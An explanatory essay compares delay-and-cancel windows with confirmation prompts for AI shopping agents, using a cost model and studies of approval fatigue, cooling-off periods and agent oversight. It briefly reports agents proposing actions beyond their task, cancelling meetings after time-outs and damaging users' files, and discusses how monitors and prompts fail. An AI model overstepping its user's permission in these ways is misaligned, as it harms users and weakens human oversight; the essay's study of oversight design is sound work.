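# Delay-and-cancel windows as an alternative to confirmation prompts for AI agent purchases

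## What is a delay-and-cancel window, and how does it differ from asking first?

AI shopping agents search for goods, choose among them and pay on a person's behalf. A rule or a model flags some of their purchases as unusual enough to check before they complete. One way to check is a delay-and-cancel window, in which the system tells the user what it will buy, waits a set time, and then buys it unless the user cancels. The more familiar way is a confirmation prompt, which blocks the purchase until the user approves it.

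A user's espresso machine breaks, and they tell an agent to replace it. The agent picks a $300 model from a shop the user has never bought from, and a rule about unfamiliar shops flags the purchase. Nothing about the order is plainly wrong. The shop may be a good specialist with the best price, or it may be a fraud that takes the money and ships nothing. Even if the shop is fine, the machine may be too tall for the kitchen shelf. What happens to the flagged order depends on how the system is designed.

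### Four designs for one purchase

Under a confirmation prompt, the user's phone shows the coffee machine, the price and the shop, with buttons to approve or refuse. If the user is on a flight or doesn't look, the agent buys nothing. Shopify, the e-commerce platform, recently added a checkout path of this kind, in which AI agents prepare a purchase and the buyer then approves it, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

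Under a delay-and-cancel window, the user gets the same details, but with a notice that the agent will order the machine at six tomorrow evening unless they tap to cancel. A user who is happy with the choice and a user who never saw the notice both do nothing, so the system cannot tell them apart and orders the machine in both cases.

Amazon already offers something close to a delay-and-cancel window. A shopper can tell its shopping assistant to buy a pair of headphones when they are 30% off, and must tick a box labelled "Auto Buy" to agree. Once the price drops and the assistant places the order, the shopper has 24 hours to cancel before the item ships, according to fine print quoted in Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*. The order uses the shopper's default card and address, and a request can stay active for up to six months, as ConsumerAffairs'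 *Amazon Rufus price alerts* explained. Amazon (2026) renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping in May and still listed auto-buy among its features in November. Unlike the espresso buyer, who approved an errand but not the specific machine or shop, Amazon's shopper has already agreed to a particular product at a particular price, perhaps months earlier, so the 24 hours mostly guard against a change of mind.

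A hold pending inquiry is easy to confuse with a delay-and-cancel window because both involve waiting. In a hold, a bank or merchant pauses the payment, looks into it (for example, by checking the shop's record or phoning the user), and then decides whether to proceed. The bank or merchant can refuse the payment even if the user never replies.

The last option is to buy at once and fix mistakes through refunds. The agent orders within seconds, and the user learns of the purchase from the receipt. This may be the least trouble for everyone if the shop honours returns, but the user doesn't know whether a shop they have never tried will do so.

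| Design | If the user stays silent | Who must act | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | The agent buys nothing | The user, to buy | After approval, when the order becomes final |
| Delay-and-cancel window | The agent buys the machine | The user, to stop it | When the timer ends, if the notice states the deadline correctly |
| Hold pending inquiry | The bank or merchant decides | The bank or merchant | When it releases the payment |
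| Buy at once, refund later | The purchase stands | The user, to get the money back | At the order, or very soon after; from then on recovery depends on a refund |

In the first two rows, a prompt and a window lead to the same result if the user reads the message in time and thinks about it: the good machine arrives and the bad one doesn't. If the user doesn't answer, a prompt stops both good and bad purchases, while a window lets them all through.

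Engineers who study automation have long treated asking first and allowing a veto as different levels of control. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, reproduces a ten-step scale running from a system that offers no help to one that acts without any human intervention. A system that "executes an action upon user approval" sits one step below a system that gives the user a limited time to veto. A system that acts and then informs the user, which is roughly the refund design, sits one step above the veto. A delay-and-cancel window therefore gives the agent more authority than a prompt does, even though it can feel gentler.

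The same chapter advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should only suggest a preferred action. Read strictly, that rules out even the confirmation prompt, since the user would have to place the order personally. But the advice was written for aviation, where a mistake can cost far more than $300, and the chapter accepts high levels of automation where uncertainty and risk are low.

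Pilots seem to want both arrangements at different times. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for automation that waits for explicit consent, most often for reasons of control. Their preference shifted toward automation that can act on its own when time was short, workload was high, or the task mattered less. These are stated preferences, not measured results, and a pilot is sitting in front of the controls while a shopper usually is not. Still, people who use agents will also be familiar with time pressure, heavy workloads and less important tasks.

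### The five parts of a window

Every delay-and-cancel window has a trigger, a notice, a timer, a means of cancelling and a point of no return. A fault in any of them can leave the user with no real chance to cancel the purchase.

The trigger is whatever starts the process. For the espresso machine, it is the rule about unfamiliar shops; for Amazon's Auto Buy, it is any order the feature places. A trigger that fires too readily is as much a problem for a window as for a prompt. The FAA chapter warns that a system built to avoid misses at all costs will probably raise frequent false alarms, and that people come to ignore or switch off alarms that are rarely true. A user who gets six notices a day will stop opening them, and this design treats an unopened notice as consent.

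The notice has to show the user what the agent will buy, when, and how to cancel. "Your order is being processed" is inadequate because it omits the shop's name, the one fact that should worry the espresso buyer. The timer sets how long the user has to cancel. The total time matters less than how much of it falls when the user is awake and able to look at a phone.

The user might cancel with a button in the notice, a reply by text message or a page in their account. The method has to work for the entire stated time and should be easy enough that the user isn't tempted to ignore the message instead. A cancel link is a poor method if it requires a password the user has forgotten.

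The point of no return is the moment after which cancelling no longer recovers the money or the goods. It is the part of the window that the agent is least likely to control. If the agent waits until the timer ends to place the order, the user can cancel freely until then because no money has moved. If the agent orders first and relies on the shop to accept a cancellation, the shop sets the deadline, so a 24-hour cancellation notice is false if the shop packs the order and refuses changes after two hours.

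### Approval fatigue and the argument for undo

Designers look for an alternative to prompts largely because of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. Coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands on a programmer's computer, have made the problem familiar. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", and users of its coding agent accept 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests are presumably fine. The trouble is that the one bad request looks just like the hundred before it. If a shopping agent asked about every carton of milk, the espresso machine from the unknown shop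 would probably get the same tap as the milk. (Anthropic's own remedy was to hand most approvals to an automated check. A delay is a different answer to the same complaint.)

Interface designers were debating confirmation dialogs decades ago. Salon reported in 2000 that the designer Jef Raskin thought people who see "Are you sure?" a few times start clicking "OK" by habit, even when they should click "Cancel". *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, an article by his son Aza Raskin in the web-design magazine A List Apart, recommends offering undo instead of a warning. He argued that closing a window and dismissing the warning become a single gesture, so the user notices a mistake only after making it, and that a more prominent warning only makes people want to dismiss it faster.

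Raskin also considered warnings that people can't dismiss by habit, such as the one in the game Guild Wars that made players type a character's name before deleting it. He objected that the player then concentrates on the typing and not on whether to delete the character. He recommended dropping the warning and letting people reverse the action afterwards. David Platt came to the same conclusion in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, a column on Microsoft's site for developers, where he compared the confirmation box to the boy who cried wolf.

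These writers argue from experience and well-chosen examples. Platt's main evidence is that he has never seen anyone read a confirmation box and click "No". Their cases also mostly concern lost work, where the computer still holds the deleted file and can restore it. It can't retrieve money sent to a shop in the same way. Readers who commented on Raskin's article raised a similar problem, that undo becomes tricky once several people are changing the same data. Purchases always have this problem, because the shop and the bank act on them too.

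One of those readers also described a way round it, which is to delay the real action so that "undo" only has to cancel something that hasn't happened yet. Gmail's Undo Send works this way. *New in Labs* (Leggett, 2009), which announced the feature, said it could not pull back an email that had already gone. Instead, Gmail held each message for five seconds and showed an "Undo" link. If the user's browser crashed during those seconds, Gmail still sent the message, so doing nothing counted as approval. By the time of *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023), users could also choose 10, 20 or 30 seconds, though the default was still five.

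Undo Send is a complete delay-and-cancel window, and it can be short because the person who has just pressed "Send" is looking at the screen with the mistake fresh in mind. The espresso buyer pressed nothing when the agent chose the shop and may not know about the purchase until the notice arrives, so a five-second window would be useless.

The undo argument explains why people need time to take back a decision, but it doesn't justify treating silence as approval. A user who swipes away notices by reflex is no better protected than one who approves prompts by reflex, unless the extra time leads them to look again.

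### Delay against thieves, and the case for silence meaning no

Long before software existed, banks used delay to guard against robbery rather than mistakes. A time lock keeps a safe shut for a set period, such as Friday evening to Monday morning, even against someone with the right key or combination. Such locks existed by 1831, but bankers at first disliked them because they kept out staff as well as thieves, as Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* recounts. The objection faded after robbers began kidnapping bank managers in the late 1860s. The first commercially successful time lock was a Sargent & Greenleaf model, which a bank in Morrison, Illinois, installed in 1874 according to a collector's history, *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*.

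The kidnappings show why a delay can stop a robber when a request for approval can't. The robber can force a manager to say yes, but the manager can't open a time-locked vault before Monday.

An ordinary time lock has no cancel button, though, and its clock starts when the bank closes the safe. In 1915, Herbert Stockwell of Los Angeles patented something closer to a delay-and-cancel window. The timer in his *Time-lock attachment* started only when somebody took the first step toward opening the safe, and the door stayed shut for, say, half an hour. A robber who waited risked capture, because the clerk had time to summon help. An honest customer who wanted money from the reserve also had to wait, but Stockwell didn't think this was a great inconvenience. If nobody intervened, the safe opened, so the protection depended on someone nearby who knew what was happening and could act on it.

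A delay-and-cancel window lets a purchase go through unless someone cancels it, but computer security settled on the opposite default. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder said that a system should refuse access unless it has a positive reason to grant it. They called this principle fail-safe defaults and traced it to E. Glaser in 1965. The page describing it also appears in Levchenko's slides for a computer security course, *CSE 127* (2017). Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, whereas one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

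Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about stored information, but their reasoning applies fairly directly to the espresso machine. Suppose the agent's message never reaches the user. With a confirmation prompt, the agent doesn't buy the machine, and within a few days the user checks why it hasn't arrived. With a delay-and-cancel window, the agent buys it. If the shop is honest, a parcel arrives and the user at least learns of the purchase. If the shop is fraudulent, no parcel comes and the first sign may be a charge on a card statement, so the most harmful failure also stays hidden longest.

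Saltzer and Schroeder also drew a distinction that partly reconciles the two traditions. In a footnote, they accepted that devices for preventing accidents are often essential, but warned against relying on them to stop a systematic attack if someone can deliberately bypass them. Undo Send guards against accidents, such as Leggett emailing the wrong Larry. A purchase window has to handle both accidents, such as the too-tall machine, and attacks, such as the fraudulent shop. It is a weak safeguard against attacks because it treats silence as consent, so an attacker who can keep the user from seeing the notice needs nothing more. With a prompt, the attacker still has to get the user to say yes, although a tired user may do so.

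Fail-safe defaults assume that denied access is a safe state, as Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, pointed out. That is mostly true when an agent is buying an espresso machine, since the buyer only has to go without it for a few days. But doing nothing can be the worse mistake when the purchase is a repeat order of medicine or the last affordable seat on a flight home.

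## When does waiting cost less than asking?

If the user doesn't respond, a confirmation prompt blocks even good purchases, while a delay-and-cancel window lets even bad ones through. Which design costs less depends on how often flagged purchases turn out to be bad, how much a bad one costs, and what users do with the messages they get. A simple cost model combines these factors.

In the model, a purchase is bad if the user would have stopped it after looking at it carefully. This includes buying from a fraudulent shop, but also buying an espresso machine from an honest shop when the machine is too tall for the user's shelf. The values below are illustrative, not measured.

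| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a flagged purchase is bad | 0.02 |
| L | Loss if a bad purchase goes through | $300 |
| M | Value lost when a good purchase fails | $20 |
| r | Prompt: chance that the user answers in time | 0.8 |
| a | Prompt: chance that a user who answers approves a bad purchase | 0.5 |
| b | Prompt: chance that a user who answers refuses a good purchase | 0.02 |
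| c | Prompt: cost of interrupting the user | $0.50 |
| d | Window: chance that the user cancels a bad purchase in time | 0.48 |
| e | Window: chance that the user cancels a good purchase by mistake | 0.01 |
| w | Window: cost of the wait when the purchase is good | $1 |
| n | Window: cost of the notice | $0.10 |

### The two formulas

The expected cost of asking, per flagged purchase, is:

q·r·a·L + (1 − q)·[(1 − r) + r·b]·M + c

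The first term is the cost of bad purchases that get past the prompt, which happens when the purchase is bad and the user answers and approves it. The second term is the cost of good purchases that fail, either because the user didn't answer (1 − r) or because they answered and refused (r·b). *M* is much smaller than the price, since a user whose purchase fails keeps the money and loses only a few days of coffee and the time it takes to find another machine.

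The last term, *c*, applies to every flagged purchase, good or bad. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible found that people were comfortable putting a dollar figure on what they would pay to avoid an interruption. The amount varied with what the person was doing and how the message arrived. In one example from their system at Microsoft Research, a phone call cost the most and a small, silent thumbnail on the screen the least.

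The expected cost of waiting is:

q·(1 − d)·L + (1 − q)·(w + e·M) + n

The first term is the cost of bad purchases that the user fails to cancel. The second is the cost of the window on good purchases, which all arrive later (*w*) and a few of which the user cancels by mistake (*e*·*M*). The notice costs *n*, which is lower than *c* because a notice doesn't require a reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) makes a similar split in its model of agents that share one human, with separate costs for notifying the person, the time the person spends answering, and the delay to the task. For a user who is happy with the espresso machine, a notice adds little beyond the cost of notification, while a prompt also adds the cost of answering.

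With the example values, asking costs about $7.13 per flagged purchase and waiting costs $4.40. Of a thousand flagged purchases in this example, 20 are bad and 980 are good. The prompt is better at stopping the bad ones, letting through 8 compared with about 10 for the window. But the prompt also loses about 212 good purchases, nearly all because nobody answered, while the window loses about 10. At $20 each, the 212 lost purchases cost more than the fraud and the bad fits combined.

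Two of the assumptions favour the window. The first is the value of *d*. To cancel a bad purchase, the user has to open the notice and recognise the problem, so 0.48 might mean that 80% of users open it and 60% of those see what is wrong. With the prompt, only 50% of users who answer see what is wrong. If that rate also applied to users who open the notice, *d* would be 0.40. At $300, waiting would then cost about $4.88, which is still less than asking, but by a smaller margin.

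The other assumption is that an unanswered prompt is never answered. In practice, a prompt can stay on the user's phone until they answer it, which raises *r*. Once *r* passes about 0.97, asking costs less than waiting even at $300, provided the delay in answering causes no loss. The case for a window therefore depends largely on prompts that go unanswered until it is too late to buy.

### Where the balance tips

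As *L* rises, the prompt's advantage as a filter counts for more. The two designs cost the same when *L* equals:

{(1 − q)·[(1 − r + r·b)·M − w − e·M] + c − n} / {q·[(1 − d) − r·a]}

The numerator is what the window saves on good purchases and interruptions, and the denominator is the extra share of bad purchases that it lets through. With the example values, the break-even loss is $3.46 divided by 0.0024, or about $1,441. Waiting costs less than asking when the loss from a bad purchase is below that amount.

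The $1,441 break-even loss assumes that *M* stays at $20 however large *L* becomes, so it doesn't show that every expensive purchase should get a prompt. Each extra dollar of *M* raises the break-even loss by about $84, so at *M* = $100 it is over $8,000. If a failed good purchase costs the user 5% of *L* and the other values stay the same, waiting is cheaper for every loss above about $75. A laptop that will be on sale at the same price tomorrow has a high *L* and a low *M*, so a prompt suits it. The last affordable seat on a flight home has a high *L* and a high *M*, so waiting may be cheaper.

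There is no break-even point if users approve too many of the bad purchases they are asked about. A prompt lets through a share *r*·*a* of bad purchases and a window lets through 1 − *d*, so the prompt stops fewer bad purchases when *a* exceeds (1 − *d*)/*r*. The window also loses fewer good purchases, so in the example, a user who approves more than 65% of the bad purchases they are asked about would do better with a window at every value of *L*.

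Asking costs less than waiting if the offer expires during the wait. Suppose the espresso machine is on sale until midnight and the window closes at six the next evening. The wait now costs about as much as losing the purchase, so *w* is $20. At *L* = $300, waiting costs about $23 and asking costs $7.13. Asking is cheaper at every *L* because the window lets through more bad purchases and also delays good ones until the sale is over. A window that closed at eleven the same night would avoid this if the user looks at their phone before then.

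### Refunds and the length of the window

*L* is the loss after any refund, which can be well below the price. At a loss of $2,000, which is above the break-even point, asking is cheaper by about $1.34. If the user can expect to recover half of that, *L* falls to $1,000 and waiting is cheaper by about $1.06. This is compatible with *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which concludes, without a cost calculation, that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs before the agent carries it out.

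Refunds come mostly from honest shops. Suppose that three in four bad purchases are machines that don't fit, which the user can return for $30 in postage, and one in four is a fraud in which the user loses the full $300. The average loss, *L*, is then $97.50. That is reasonable for a rule that flags all large orders, but too low for one that flags unfamiliar shops, where fraud probably makes up more of the bad purchases. A system with several triggers should use a different *L* for each.

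The designer also has to choose the window's length, *T*. A longer window raises *d* by giving the user more chances to see the notice, but it also raises *w*. Extending the window is worthwhile as long as *q*·*L* times the gain in *d* exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rise in *w*. Suppose *q* is 0.02 and an extra day raises *d* by 0.1 and *w* by $1. If *L* is $300, the extra day saves $0.60 on average and costs $0.98. It is worthwhile only when *L* is above $490.

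How fast *d* rises depends on how quickly people deal with messages, which varies widely. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software agents that handled meetings and lunch orders for a research group at the University of Southern California. People took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to say whether they wanted to give a talk.

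An early version of the system gave the user five minutes to answer and then let the agent decide, much like a delay-and-cancel window. This led to what the researchers called dramatic failures. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. The reply times help to explain these failures. If replies follow the exponential curve used in the researchers' analysis, 63% of answers from people at their desks arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of answers from people with a handheld do. When the average reply takes two days, only 39% arrive within 24 hours.

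Scerri and colleagues then worked out when an agent should take a decision back from a silent user. It should do so if the expected harm from waiting longer ever exceeds how much better the user's decision would be than the agent's. If the harm from delay builds up at a steady rate, and the user is as likely to reply in the next hour as in the last one, the agent should leave the decision with the user indefinitely, which is a reason not to use a window. The broken espresso machine is roughly like this, since each morning without coffee is about as annoying as the one before. A deadline makes sense for a fare that climbs faster as the flight fills up, provided the agent's choice isn't much worse than the user's.

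Their agents could also gain time, for example by moving a meeting back 15 minutes. In the plotted case, this helped most when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high. A shopping agent could similarly ask the shop to hold the item, which would reduce *w* without shortening the window.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of comparing these costs is much older than shopping agents. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used expected utility to decide when software should act without being told to. His test case was LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. The user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either gives it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a utility. The program weights the utilities by the probabilities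 and picks the option with the higher expected utility, which means acting whenever the probability that the user wants help is above a threshold, *p\**.

Horvitz then added the option of asking. Asking first is usually less annoying than giving unwanted help, but usually less useful than giving wanted help right away. Asking is therefore best when the program is moderately sure that the user wants help. This replaces the single threshold with two, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. Both depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive to someone deep in other work, so the program needs to be surer before it acts.

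The same calculation works for purchases, with waiting as a fourth option. Buying at once costs *q*·*L*, and refusing to buy costs (1 − *q*)·*M*. With *L* at $300 and the other example values unchanged, the cheapest choice depends on *q*:

| Chance the purchase is bad | Buy at once | Wait | Ask | Don't buy | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.50 | $2.07 | $5.40 | $19.90 | Buy at once |
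| 2% | $6.00 | $4.40 | $7.13 | $19.60 | Wait |
| 10% | $30.00 | $16.78 | $16.39 | $18.00 | Ask |
| 20% | $60.00 | $32.26 | $27.96 | $16.00 | Don't buy |

Without a window, the agent should buy at once if *q* is below 2.6%, ask if it is between 2.6% and 11.2%, and not buy the machine if it is higher. With a window, waiting is best from 0.9% to 9.0%, and asking is best only from 9.0% to 11.2%. This range is narrow because the example user approves half of the bad purchases. If the user were more attentive and approved only a tenth of them (*a* = 0.1), asking would be best from 2.6% to 38%.

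LookOut never treated silence as consent. If the user ignored its question, the program waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help. Disappearing without acting seems right for a calendar assistant, since a user who wanted the appointment could still click on the program's icon.

### Recent work on when agents should ask

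Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply similar reasoning to agents built on language models. Most compare acting with asking and leave out the option of acting when the user doesn't respond, but they show which inputs to the cost model are least reliable.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives the simplest rule. The agent should hand a decision to a human if its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). With a 50-cent interruption and a $300 loss, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.8% sure. This is far stricter than the 97.4% implied by the thresholds above, because the rule assumes that the human always answers and is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) relaxes that assumption for a junior agent that can pass its work to a more senior one. The threshold falls as the senior agent becomes less reliable, so a junior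 agent that is 98% sure and nearly finished should only pass its work to one that is right more than 98% of the time.

All of these rules need a decent estimate of *q*, which the agent may not have. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings. The models overestimated their own accuracy in about two-thirds of the cases compared. They also differed in how sure they had to be before acting. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano needed 91%. Training one model to work through the costs step by step made its choices almost perfect when the researchers supplied its accuracy, but its score fell to about 84% when they didn't. The model therefore had more trouble estimating its accuracy than weighing the costs. An agent that underestimates *q* will use a window, or buy at once, when it should have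 asked.

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to check each action an agent proposes and choose between carrying it out, asking the user and refusing. These are close to Horvitz's three options. An operator can change how readily the small model asks by adjusting a threshold, without retraining it. The strongest general-purpose models they compared it with chose correctly only about 70–73% of the time. Some models avoided one error by making the other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, asked about fewer than 4% of the actions it should simply have carried out, but went ahead with more than 57% of those it should have asked about. The tests used office software such as email and ticketing systems, so the figures may not carry over to shopping.

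A question can also do more than a confirmation prompt by improving the agent's choice before it is made. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents ask only when the expected improvement in the final choice outweighed the burden on the user. One test removed details from shopping requests, so "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". Across all their tests, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But when they set a very high penalty for questions in a guessing game, an agent that never asked did better. For the espresso buyer, asking "how much room is there under your shelf?" lowers *q* before the agent has chosen a machine. A prompt that shows only the price and the shop probably wouldn't remind the buyer about the shelf.

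Horvitz's analysis covers a single decision, whereas a shopping trip has many steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled where to place checks in a long task, weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find and redo a mistake that has spread to later steps. In their study of 48 people, 81% preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end, and participants finished 13.5% faster with the checks along the way. The tasks included filling a shopping cart, but the model includes only time, and people could redo any step that went wrong. The study is therefore better evidence for checking the choice of machine early than for how to handle the payment.

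The delay from asking also depends on what other questions are waiting. Wang and colleagues studied a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. If the manager is available half the time and two purchases are waiting for answers, the second one answered waits two extra periods on average. They proved that no score based on one task alone can always pick the best question to answer first, because that depends on the other tasks in the queue. They also found that an agent with other useful work left, such as comparing delivery costs, may do better to ask early, since the answer can arrive while it works. A delay-and-cancel window lets purchases go ahead without waiting in this queue, but a manager with ten notices to read may not reach the one about a bad purchase before its window closes.

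### Changing habits, adaptive attackers and permission

The cost model treats *a* and *d* as fixed, but they depend on how many messages the user has already had. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a limit and then gets two percentage points worse with each further request. With a limit of 25, the reviewer's *a* would pass the 0.65 mark at the 58th prompt. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. Turan assumed the shape of the decline rather than measuring it in people, so the exact numbers mean little. The direction is plausible, though, and *d* would probably fall over time because users tire of notices too.

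A thief who learns how the system works can also lower *d*, for instance by timing an order so that the window runs overnight. A value of *d* measured on ordinary mistakes would then be far too high for such thefts.

Another objection is that permission shouldn't be part of this calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also scores an agent's options by weighing their benefits against downsides such as interruptions and mistakes, but it doesn't let a large benefit make up for a lack of permission. The espresso buyer asked for a machine, so it is reasonable to ask whether a prompt or a window would serve them better. But if they had told the agent never to buy from unfamiliar shops, a saving of $2.73 per purchase wouldn't entitle it to start a cancellation window for an order from one.

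## Do people see the notice and cancel in time?

The cost model used guesses for how often users approve a bad purchase at a confirmation prompt and how often they cancel one after getting a notice. Researchers have measured the first rate with AI agents. Much of the evidence on the second comes from cooling-off periods, an older kind of window in which the law gives a buyer a few days to back out of a contract.

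### How carefully people answer prompts

Claude Code's 97% approval rate doesn't show what users do when a request is plainly bad. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

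The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, approval fatigue explains the drop from 17% to 5% more readily than low stakes do.

People did better when the requests were about everyday errands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 11 actions that the job required and seven that went beyond it. In one group, 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the extra ones. They were somewhat less likely to approve the two extra actions that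 cost money, with 35% accepting $12 travel insurance and 32% accepting a $25 airport lounge pass.

In the cost model's example, a window was always better than a prompt once users approved more than 65% of bad purchases. The coding testers were above that threshold, approving 86% of the dangerous commands, while Yan's participants were below it, approving about a third of the unwanted purchases.

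Shoppers are probably closer to Yan's participants, at least at first. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and gave the amount, whereas a coding prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, counts problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 (including some of those 80), the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

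Claude Code's users also push back more when they have something meaningful to judge. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but taste matters in shopping too. A prompt about buying an espresso machine includes the product, price and shop, so it is more like a plan than a request to run a command.

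That care might not last. The whole session in Yan's study took about 11 minutes, participants in the prompt group spent about eight seconds on each action, and nobody saw as many as 50 prompts. A shopper who has used an agent for six months may behave more like the tired coding testers.

A run of approvals is also poor evidence of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work, rather than because they trust the agent more. A shopping agent that stopped flagging unfamiliar shops after ten approvals in a row might be relying on approvals the user gave without reading the prompts.

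### Seeing the notice

To cancel a bad purchase in time, a user has to see the notice, recognise the problem and bother to act. The cost model put the chance of this, *d*, at 0.48, on the assumption that everyone who spotted a problem would cancel. If one in five of those people didn't bother, *d* would fall to about 0.38.

Many buyers don't know they can cancel. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) includes a telephone survey of 1,500 people in the Australian state. Although 85% had heard of cooling-off periods, a third of those who had bought something covered by one didn't know about it at the time. Awareness was lower for purchases from telemarketers, at 57%. Only 34% of people who had bought a used car or a home knew they had three days to cancel.

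Of the buyers who did know about the cooling-off period, 57% had heard about it from the salesperson and only 27% had found it in the contract. A survey of American sellers found a similar pattern. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports that in 2010, law professor Jeff Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and got answers from 200. Among sellers that gave only written notice of the right to cancel, 53% said no customer ever used it, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned it aloud. Some of the gap may have another cause, because sellers who mention the right may differ in other ways and all of them answered from memory. But one contractor admitted to not mentioning the right because doing so might give a customer the idea of cancelling.

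One company in the Victorian study sold "wealth education" at seminars for $3,000 to $6,000. Its representative recalled that the one time it promoted the refund period, about 70% of customers asked for their money back. This is one person's recollection about a product that people had unusually good reason to regret, but it shows how much cancellation rates can depend on whether buyers know they can cancel.

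Users should notice an agent's message more often than a clause in a contract, since it arrives separately and has no other purpose. But it competes with everything else on the user's phone. Scerri and colleagues found that replies on a handheld device took an hour on average, which is only a rough guide because the replies were to office questions, not purchases. Records of how quickly people open bank alerts would be a closer guide, because those alerts also arrive on the phone and concern money.

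### Recognising a bad purchase

Buyers who know they can cancel may have no reason to do so until the goods arrive. Sovern recounts a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored to evaluate its three-day right to cancel doorstep sales. About 80% of the buyers covered by the rule said they had heard about the right before agreeing to the purchase, yet none had used it. Only 28 buyers were less than very satisfied, and only seven reported being dissatisfied before the product arrived. About 82% of buyers received the product after the three days had run out.

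The espresso buyer has the same problem if the machine is too tall. If the notice gives only the name and price, the buyer won't find out until the machine doesn't fit under the shelf, long after the window has closed. Listing the dimensions would help if the buyer thinks to measure. A fraudulent shop is easier to catch in advance, because the notice can include the shop's name and the buyer can look it up.

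Shoppers returned 8.77% of US retail sales in 2012, according to figures that Sovern cites, while nearly three quarters of the sellers in his own survey said that 2% of customers or fewer cancelled. He warns against reading much into the comparison, since the returns include gifts and fraud. Still, the gap is consistent with people judging a product more easily once they have it in front of them. If so, a cancellation window can't replace a right to return the goods.

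### Bothering to cancel

Sovern's survey suggests that very few people cancel. Of the 155 businesses that gave cooling-off notices, 35% said that no customer ever cancelled within the three days, and another 29% put the rate below 1%. In a second 1981 survey he describes, executives of direct-selling companies reported that customers cancelled about 0.3% of contracts, though a third of the executives didn't know their company's figure or left cancellations to distributors.

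Consumer Affairs Victoria found much more use of the right to cancel. About 8% of the people it surveyed had cancelled a purchase within a cooling-off period in the previous two years. That is nearly one in five of the 43% who had made or cancelled a purchase that qualified for one.

The results differ partly because the surveys counted different things. Sovern asked sellers what share of customers cancelled, while the Victorian survey asked people whether they had cancelled anything in two years, during which some made several purchases. The type of product also matters. Most of Sovern's sellers were home improvement contractors, and nobody in the Victorian survey had cancelled a building contract. Victorian builders and their customers negotiate at length, so people with doubts tend to drop out before they sign. The typical cancellation in that survey was of a gas or electricity contract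 agreed to on the phone or at the door. An agent's purchase is more like the energy contract because the user hasn't spent weeks thinking about the product, so Sovern's figures probably understate how often users would cancel.

A right to cancel could also be useful even if few buyers use it. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that sellers might be offering better deals because buyers can back out, though he thought it equally possible that the right did no good. An agent's window is unlikely to affect shops this way. If the agent places the order only after the timer ends, the espresso shop won't know there was a window.

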